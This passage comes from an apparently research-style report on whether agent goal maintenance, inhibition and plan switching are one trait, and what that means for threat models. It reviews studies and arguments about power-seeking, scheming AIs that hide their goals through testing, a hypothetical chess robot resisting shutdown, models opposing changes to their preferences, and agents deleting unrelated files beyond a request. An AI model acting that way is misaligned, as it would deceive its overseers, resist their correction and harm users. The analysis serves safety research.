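GPT-5.5 had low accuracy but completed most turns, because it kept calling the working tools along with others. The other three models were much more likely to stick to a fixed routine. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro started with group A and was still using it when group C took over. It wrote "All failed", took a time from a tool meant for comparing time zones, and drafted the invitation anyway.

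A locked routine indicates poor plan switching only if the agent had already settled on a plan. DeepSeek had settled on B before the change to C in 12 of 16 runs, and Gemini in 10. When they then missed C, DeepSeek went back to B 100% of the time and Gemini 93%, which is the classic perseverative error. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs. It had trouble finding a working group, much like the small models that never found a card-sorting rule.

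The added instruction told agents to reuse whichever tool had just worked, to change groups as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups in one turn. GPT-5.5 had lost most of its accuracy by mixing groups, so much of its improvement may come from the ban on mixing. DeepSeek's result is better evidence of improved switching, because DeepSeek had missed the new group on more than a third of turns and stopped doing so with the instruction. Ye also tested clearer feedback by making failed tools report that they were temporarily unavailable. This hardly changed either model's accuracy, although the test used only a few runs.

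The instruction involves all three capacities, because it tells the agent to stay with what works, hold back the alternatives and switch after a failure. But Ye did not measure goal maintenance or inhibition alongside switching, so DeepSeek might also have become better or worse at remembering a customer's constraints. The set-up could provide part of the answer, because the copies in which B keeps working test whether an agent stays with a good plan, and the tools for sending emails without permission test restraint. However, Ye's comparison of the two sets of instructions does not score these separately.

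Another of Ye's interventions made every model use fewer groups of tools but did not make every model more accurate. When the descriptions presented the groups as rival providers instead of parts of one service, agents used fewer groups in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. In a cloud-storage task with five groups, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five to calling about one, and its accuracy rose from 0.00 to 0.28. Gemini narrowed its calls almost as much, but its accuracy stayed near zero because it usually committed to a group that didn't work.

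### Wrong moves and wrong maps

An agent may also choose badly because it misunderstands its situation. In their maze study of GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues tried to separate this from a failure to pursue the goal. They compared every move with the shortest route to the goal. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% in 7 by 7 grids to 79% in 15 by 15 grids. It was 100% in grids without walls and 67% in the densest mazes.

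They then used a probe, a small classifier that recovers information from a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of the maze. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it recovered walls less clearly. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many failures therefore seem to come from false beliefs about the maze, with the agent still heading for the goal. Some of these matches must be luck, because an open grid often has two best moves out of four, and the share was highest (88%) in grids with few walls.

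The useless key that drew the agent off course did little harm. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs and still reached the goal in 99%. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. With the key present, it reached the goal in 71% of runs, whichever route it took, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. That difference is too small to be sure of from 100 pairs of runs. Choosing the key's route is also weak evidence of poor inhibition, because both routes were optimal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress the association.

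After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map recovered by one probe fell from 75% to 60%, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. The maze and the goal were still in the prompt for the model to read again, so these changes don't necessarily mean that the goal faded as the agent acted.

### Editing a goal inside the model

Information that a probe can recover may not affect what the model does. When Arghal and colleagues changed the internal activity at a single layer, the agent's moves stayed the same. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once.

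Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with a programming model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They gave it lists of two to four operations to program in order, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, and the researchers found 122 whose output specified the next operation. From this output they could usually tell what the model would do next before it began to write the code. When they copied the output into the model as it worked on a program in a different language, it usually wrote the same operation in that language.

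Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps returning to the task description, compares it with the code so far, and works on whatever remains. The model does not appear to carry its goal forward from word to word, because the goal becomes readable only after about layer 40 of 64, which leaves too few layers to pass it along a lengthy piece of code. To test their proposal, they made a larger set of 250 heads read a different task's description partway through. The model then moved to that task's next operation in about 94% of cases. They also altered what the heads searched for, so that the model acted as if it had already finished an operation. This produced the predicted next operation 57% of the time, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

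This is the best evidence so far that goal maintenance and plan switching depend on comparing the situation with the goal. But moving to the next item on a list is much easier than abandoning a failed plan. Sen Sharma and colleagues also did not tempt the model with a wrong action, and they add that models of this size don't reliably hold to a goal when they meet an obstacle. Researchers could test whether all three capacities share this mechanism by disrupting the same heads and then measuring each capacity.

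If agents work by rereading their instructions, deleting an instruction should remove any restraint that depends on it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent preparing to reverse a failed software update, with orders not to change the live system. The order stayed in the context in one run but was left out of a summary in another. The agent's first two steps were the same in both runs, but its third differed, once a tool for changing the live system had become available. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on requests with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the share of tasks in which the agent did something outside the request, such as deleting unrelated files, from 0% to 17%.

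These experiments show that inhibition can fail when the rule is missing. They can't show that an agent that retained its rules more reliably would be better at resisting temptation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the type of rule also matters. As the context grows, agents follow prohibitions less reliably but keep following rules that require an action. This may be because obeying a requirement leaves examples in the history for the agent to imitate, while obeying a prohibition leaves none.

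Researchers can also push a model's internal activity in a direction associated with one kind of behaviour. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports that this changed how often models jumped between clusters of related ideas, although the effect depended on the model and the layer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that researchers could tell how decided an agent was about its next action, but a targeted push produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. If a push like this didn't affect inhibition, it might simply have been too weak, so the result would be poor evidence that inhibition is separate.

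### Training that helps one thing and harms another

Training alters a model more thoroughly than a prompt does. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for finishing long tasks. They then gave the original and trained models identical situations and scored 16 attempts by each at the next step. The trained model did better in only 43% of situations in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, and in 47% in a programming task. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the step, these figures rose to 66% and 67%. After such a mistake, the trained model also finished the game 51% of the time, compared with 39% for the original, and the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 23%.

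So training made the model better at recovering from errors and, if anything, slightly worse at ordinary steps. These two measures match the three capacities only loosely, however. Recovery may take one corrected step rather than a new plan, and ordinary steps test general skill more than inhibition. The reward may also explain the pattern, because an agent rewarded only for the final result is not penalized for a mistake it later repairs. In *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), where rewards depended on progress and errors at every turn, a small robot-control model improved by 23 percentage points at recovery and by 10 points at finishing without any error.

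A customer-service agent trained to handle tool failures also did as well as before when every tool worked. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on shop tasks with unreliable tools. Some tasks required retrying a tool, others required switching to an equivalent one, and others were impossible, so the agent should have stopped. When tools failed but alternatives existed, the trained agent solved 39% of tasks, up from 32% before training. Stopping is the behaviour here that most resembles inhibition, but *Bench2Robust* did not score it because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly.

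Training in mathematical reasoning often makes models worse at keeping to instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, gave models maths problems with added rules, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. They also trained models themselves, to compare each one before and after. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Maths accuracy | Answers that follow every rule |
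|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Imitating long worked solutions | 23.1% | 7.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 7.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28.4% | 10.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with an extra reward for format | 24.8% | 14.5% |

This was the largest fall. The other three models that Fu and colleagues trained lost about two points at most, from scores of 10% or less, so the general pattern is less certain than it looks from this table. The rules also applied to single answers, not to long tasks with tools. But *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in coding agents. Without specific instruction-following training, reinforcement learning tended to make models stop following constraints in the system message, and more than half of agentic tasks received no reward because the model broke a constraint.

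Poor goal maintenance probably explains part of the decline. When Fu and colleagues repeated the rules at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the share of its answers that followed all of them rose from 44% to 59%, but its maths accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and also found that explicit reasoning can make them follow instructions less well. This decline is avoidable, since Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, used a model's own internal signals to train it to follow instructions without losing reasoning performance.

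Reasoning training can also weaken a kind of restraint. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer. Models with reasoning training did worse than the versions they came from, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that training models to reason more efficiently reduces the problem. Fu and colleagues likewise found that models followed more rules when training limited the length of their reasoning. Long reasoning may therefore harm both instruction-keeping and restraint, which would support the view that goal-directedness is a single trait. However, this evidence comes from different studies of different models, and none of the studies checked whether the same model lost both together.

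Other training results suggest that inhibition may itself consist of several capacities. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models for ten steps on one unanswerable arithmetic problem, and the models became better at declining to answer on seven benchmarks in subjects from history to graduate-level science. The change was in internal directions separate from those for deduction and for refusing unsafe requests. This separation is only weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

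Refusals can also weaken while a model's knowledge stays intact. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on seven chat models that were trained further on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. All 21 resulting versions complied more with harmful requests, with a median rise of 22 points, although their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Most training on narrower tasks had little effect. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that training on agentic tasks also reduced refusals. In these cases, training meant to make a model more useful also reduced its restraint. However, refusal is an imperfect measure of inhibition because it also depends on what the developer has taught the model to consider acceptable.

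Research on alignment training, which aims to give models good values and behaviour, offers an analogy for how far a change might spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut one model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that its effects are often confined to narrow contexts. If goal-directedness behaves similarly, whether improving one capacity improves the others may depend as much on the training method as on how the capacities are related. But neither source is evidence about the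 three capacities, because having good values is different from controlling one's actions.

### The missing experiment

Together, the training studies are evidence against the strongest single-trait view, in which anything that improves one capacity improves the others. They are weaker evidence that the capacities are separate, because a training method can have side effects on two capacities that share a mechanism. No published study appears to have altered one of the three capacities in an agent and then measured all three.

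Such a study could start with one open model and make four copies. The researchers would train one copy on goal maintenance, one on inhibition and one on plan switching. The fourth would get the same amount of training on tasks that demand little of any of them. All four would then take tests of all three capacities in a setting that the training had not covered, such as a warehouse after training in a bank. The result for each pair of capacities could be a ratio:

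carry-over = gain in the untrained capacity / gain in the trained capacity

Both gains would be relative to the fourth copy and in units comparable across tests, such as standard deviations across models. If training in maintenance raised maintenance by 0.5 and inhibition by 0.1, the carry-over ratio would be 0.2. Ratios near 1 in all six directions would support a single trait, and ratios near 0 would support separate capacities. A negative ratio would mean that strengthening one capacity weakens another, as in Herd and colleagues' simulated brain, where stronger goal maintenance slowed switching. The ratios could also differ by direction. For instance, maintenance training might improve inhibition while inhibition training left maintenance unchanged.

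Researchers would need several copies of the model for each kind of training, because random variation in training can change how a model behaves. In the study of harmful requests, this variation made three versions of the same model, trained on the same data, differ in compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. They would also need to test several model families to find out whether the result is general.

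Using prompts instead of training would take fewer resources. Researchers could remove the ban on mixing tools from Ye's instruction and test whether agents that switch more readily also keep to a user's constraints and resist tempting requests. If all three capacities improved, whether through prompting or training, researchers could then disrupt the attention heads that read the goal and check whether the gains disappeared together.

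## What each answer means for threat models built on coherent agents

Many arguments about dangerous AI begin with an agent that has a harmful goal and is good at pursuing it. If goal maintenance, inhibition and plan switching are separate capacities, an agent could be good at one and bad at another. This would weaken some of these arguments more than others, because some of their steps depend on a particular capacity, while others depend only on consistent preferences, which an agent can have even if it is poor at all three.

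### What the arguments require of an agent

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. The main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference transcript, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, since it couldn't play while unplugged, and to acquire more computing power, if necessary at other people's expense, since that would improve its play. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

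The robot has these reasons as long as it prefers some outcomes to others and has a rough idea of what leads to them. Omohundro expects its preferences to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and never end up better off. A system that can rewrite itself would have a reason to remove circular preferences like these.

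Acting on these reasons also requires plan switching. For example, if the designers deny the system access to its own code, Omohundro expects it to treat this as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden computations. An agent that kept repeating the blocked move would have the same reason to protect itself but far less chance of succeeding. So if the capacities are separable, the argument about what agents have reason to do still holds, but the prediction that they will manage to do it is weaker.

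The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds a longer argument on weaker assumptions about the agent. It has six steps:

1. People become able to build very capable systems that plan and that understand what power would let them do.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive.
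4. Some of the dangerous ones seek power once they are in use.
5. Their efforts add up until people lose control for good.
6. That loss is a catastrophe.

Carlsmith only needs such a system to do something close to what a person does when planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. That requires goal maintenance for as long as the plan lasts, but not consistent preferences over everything that might happen. Carlsmith does not assume that the system maximises expected utility, plans in every situation or keeps the same objectives in all circumstances. It may even consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans by itself.

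The fifth step depends most on plan switching, because people would be trying to stop the agent. Carlsmith contrasts such an agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Inhibition matters less, since an agent that grabs power clumsily is still seeking power, although people are more likely to notice in time.

Scheming requires more of an agent. In *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a schemer is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. It has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training episode, and conclude that scoring well now will help it gain power. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that a model would scheme if it was trained with the standard methods of 2023, pursued goals coherently, understood its situation, and was somewhat more capable than humans.

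A schemer needs inhibition because its real goal will often push it to behave differently from the model it is pretending to be. Carlsmith imagines two workers on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion makes him gentler and distracts him. If a schemer has a 99% chance of concealing its goal in each of 500 independent tests, its chance of getting through all of them without a slip is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If its chance in each test is 99.99%, the overall chance is about 95%. So thorough testing would catch most schemers whose inhibition is even slightly weak, provided that the testers recognised the slips.

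The schemer also has to switch plans, abandoning its well-practised good behaviour when an opportunity comes. Carlsmith therefore thinks there is a case that scheming requires a higher standard of goal-directedness than the training tasks do. This objection is weaker for anyone who already assumes the kind of agent that most threat models describe.

Agent benchmarks measure whether an agent keeps to instructions in its context, but scheming requires a different kind of goal maintenance. A schemer's goal would have to be in the model itself, survive further training, and lead to the same strategy in thousands of conversations that share no memory. An agent could forget a bank's refund rule after a hundred steps and still have such a goal, so a low score on today's maintenance tests is weak evidence against scheming. Carlsmith doubts that a schemer's goals would reliably survive, because training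 continues to alter the model after the scheming starts.

### How many models would have all three capacities

Suppose a dangerous plan works only if a model exceeds some threshold on each of three capacities, and 10% of models pass each threshold. If the capacities are independent, the share of models that pass all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they are perfectly correlated, the same models pass all three thresholds, so the share is 10%, which is 100 times as large.

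Real correlations probably lie somewhere in between. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of capacities is equally correlated, the shares are as follows:

| Correlation between capacities | Pass all three when 10% pass each | Pass all three when 50% pass each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 35% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

If the three capacities were perfectly correlated, a test of any one would identify exactly the models that have all three, and a regulator could track the risk with a single measure. At a correlation of 0.8, a reasonable minimum for calling the capacities one trait, only 41% of the models that pass one threshold pass all three, so most of the models flagged by a single test would be false alarms. The test would still catch every model that passes all three, so it could serve as a simple first check.

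Separable capacities also give less protection than the first column suggests. If the share of models passing each threshold rises from 10% to 50% as models improve, the share passing all three rises fivefold when the capacities coincide, but 125-fold when they are independent. The weakest capacity can therefore prevent long schemes for a while, then quite suddenly stop preventing them. If there is only one trait, no capacity lags behind the others, so the danger arrives earlier but is easier to predict.

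These figures describe a model picked at random, but companies choose models to suit the job. A company that needs an agent for week-long projects will look for one that remembers its instructions, ignores distractions and recovers from setbacks. Even if few models have all three capacities, companies may use those few for much of the work.

### What an average hides

Suppose one agent scores 65 on each capacity, and another scores 95 on maintenance, 20 on inhibition and 80 on plan switching. Both average 65, but if a long scheme needs at least 60 on each, only the first agent could carry it out. The lowest score would also be a poor guide to overall danger, because the second agent might cause more accidents.

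Suppose the second agent must keep a company's website running without touching the customer database. Days later, both instructions are still in its context. When the site slows down, deleting old customer records is the obvious fix, and the agent deletes them. It would make a poor schemer because it would probably give itself away early, but an agent that keeps working for longer has more time to do damage. An agent with one serious lapse per hundred hours of work will average 0.02 lapses per task if it loses its goal after two hours, and 0.4 if it keeps going for forty. Improving goal maintenance alone would make each task twenty times as risky. Training that rewards only finished work could plausibly produce this profile.

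Strong inhibition with weak plan switching is harder to spot. For example, an agent that ships medicines for a wholesaler might refuse to skip safety checks, ignore customers who claim special permission, and get top marks on every test of restraint. When the manufacturer reports that a batch is contaminated, the same agent might read the notice, be able to explain what it means, and keep shipping the batch because that is what it has done for the past month. Tests that tempt an agent to break a rule would never reveal this weakness, because finding it requires a test in which a good plan becomes harmful partway through.

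Such an agent would be less worrying as a schemer. It might hide a harmful goal very well and then fail to act on it, because it could not stop the good behaviour it had practised. It would also be poor at avoiding shutdown if its first attempt failed. But people might have trouble correcting it, for the same reason that it failed to react to the contaminated batch, even though it had no goal of resisting them.

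An average can also hide changes between versions of the same model. Suppose the old version takes a forbidden action in 10% of tasks and repeats a failed plan in 5%, while the new version takes a forbidden action in 5% and repeats a failed plan in 10%. The average failure rate is 7.5% for both, although the new version has better inhibition and worse plan switching.

### Do agents fail like a hot mess?

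In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed what became known as the hot mess theory: as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal. If this holds for AI, an advanced system that goes wrong is more likely to blunder than to pursue a harmful goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

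Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one run to the next. The main measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

On programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic checks the model's code passed. If a model passes a check in a fraction p of runs, its error on that check is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals p. A model that fails a check every time scores 0, and one that fails it once in ten runs scores 0.9.

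Across several checks, error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error. Two models can therefore have the same success rate but different error-incoherence. A model that passes each of two checks half the time scores 0.5, while one that always passes the first and always fails the second scores 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about an AI's attitude to things like its own survival. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every run.

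Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate. On the programming tasks, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more coherent and possibly less. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

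Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E, so averaging 32 removes about 97% of it. But this works poorly for agents, which usually can't take an action 32 times and keep the average.

In their summary, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals the AI wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. In this report's terms, the distraction is a failure of goal maintenance or inhibition.

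The forum writer RobertM objects in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that the measure describes only the make-up of a model's errors, so a very reliable model whose few remaining errors are random would count as highly incoherent. This can be misleading. Under the formula for a single programming check, a model that improves from passing 50% of the time to 90% makes a fifth as many errors, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

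The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and they revised their summary to make clear that it concerns only errors. They also argued that the measure is still relevant, because if a model pursues a wrong goal but most of its errors are random, its copies are less likely to pursue the same wrong goal. This matters for scheming because copies that share no memory can work together over a long period only if each arrives at much the same plan.

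But consistent errors can have causes other than a wrong goal. A model that never learned a fact will give the same wrong answer every time. An agent that repeats a failed plan in every run will also make consistent errors, and it would count as coherent under the measure even though its problem is that it switches plans poorly. One commenter also pointed out that random behaviour can be the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses.

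*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the main finding. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers seem plausible than a short one. If so, the extra variance in longer runs may come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This explanation is reasonable for the multiple-choice results but less convincing for the programming tasks, where the models had no list of answers to choose from.

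Schemers are the hardest case for this method. The researchers say a schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, but this is true only once it acts on its goal. If it behaves well in every test, its only visible errors will be ordinary mistakes, and it will look error-prone but harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that the failures of mid-2025 models on long tasks varied from run to run, but weak evidence about whether more advanced models will have harmful goals.

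### Coherent preferences in a questionnaire

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the hot mess theory. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the model's choices as well as possible:

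P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. If x has a utility of 1, y has a utility of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, like the example with Memphis, New York and Chicago. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the probability was below 1%. These models also gave the answer with the highest utility to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

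Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences, similar to what Omohundro predicted of the chess robot. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that models actively resist such changes.

The two studies' findings are compatible because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still solve a hard programming problem differently each time. Neither study measures goal maintenance, inhibition or plan switching. In the preference study, the model makes each choice in response to a single question, so it has no plan to remember or abandon.

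A preference matters for most threat models only if it affects what the agent does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences have this effect in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first confirmed that the models had consistent preferences, with fitted utilities correctly predicting 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if their work was judged the best. Three other models compared the results without knowing whether each piece was written for a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome.

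| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The confidence interval for the first figure runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the models' own preferences made no detectable difference. The other rows show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could tell. The last row also shows that the models did not ignore what their work would fund, since they wrote worse when it would fund something harmful, perhaps because developers train them to avoid helping with harmful projects.

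Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model. That seems right when motivation is measured by the quality of the model's writing, but writing well for a sponsor is an indirect way to get an outcome. A model might not believe the sponsor is real, or might have a preference that affects its behaviour only when it can bring about the outcome directly. A better test for agents would let them spend money or choose tools in ways that favour one outcome over another.

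Preferences inferred from actions may be more useful than those from questionnaires. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results, and the preferences implied by these choices described their actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates what a model prefers from flaws in how it decides, including a bias towards repeating earlier choices, which a single choice can't reveal. An agent with clear preferences could therefore look coherent in a questionnaire and still keep repeating a failed plan.

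Other work questions whether the preferences are consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge a person's preferences in amounts of money. If a person would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, then $7 should be fair compensation for swapping the mug for the pen. The models' answers did not fit together like this, and no single utility function could reproduce them. But these were judgments about what a person would pay, so they don't directly contradict the finding about the models' own choices. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raises a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values and shows that a narrow experiment with selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of those values.

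### Separate capacities do not make agents safe

If the capacities are separate, an agent whose model lacks one of them could still do a lot of harm, because the harness can often supply what the model lacks. At the bank, the harness could repeat the rules before each decision, block any refund above the limit, and make the model try something else after three identical failures. The agent as a whole would then have better maintenance, inhibition and plan switching than the model inside it.

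A team of agents can also make up for its members' weaknesses. One agent might keep track of the goal, another suggest new plans, and a third check each action before the others carry it out. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking allows for this, since the planner may consist of many systems. A criminal could assemble such a team as easily as a bank could. Tests of single models would underestimate what the team can do.

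A harness is less likely to help an agent pursue a secret goal. A bank's harness reminds the agent of the bank's rules, and a checker looks for violations, which makes it harder for the agent to pursue anything else. A scheming agent that lacked a capacity would need to make up for it with resources it controlled, such as private notes or other agents that shared its goal. Separable capacities are therefore somewhat more reassuring about scheming than about misuse, because in misuse the person giving the orders also builds the harness.

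An agent that is incoherent by any measure can still do serious harm. The distracted operator of the nuclear plant, for example, could do so without having a harmful goal. A commenter on RobertM's critique also points out that a less coherent agent could overpower a more coherent one if it were intelligent enough.

### A single trait does not make goals harmful

Strong goal-directedness can serve any goal, so treating it as a sign of bad intentions is the opposite mistake. A more goal-directed agent at the bank would be more likely to give the customer the required notice and less likely to credit her account too early. It would also be better at stopping when told to, if its goal included that.

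The threat models also depend on a premise about what the goal is. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its goal gives no weight to people, and he recommends building systems with cooperative goals. If the three capacities were one trait, a regulator could therefore learn from a high score how much depends on a system's goal, but not what that goal is.

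In Mazeika and colleagues' study, larger models were more opposed to gaining power through force, but also more opposed to having their preferences changed. If models acted on these preferences, stronger goal-directedness would make their goals harder to change, whether those goals were good or bad.
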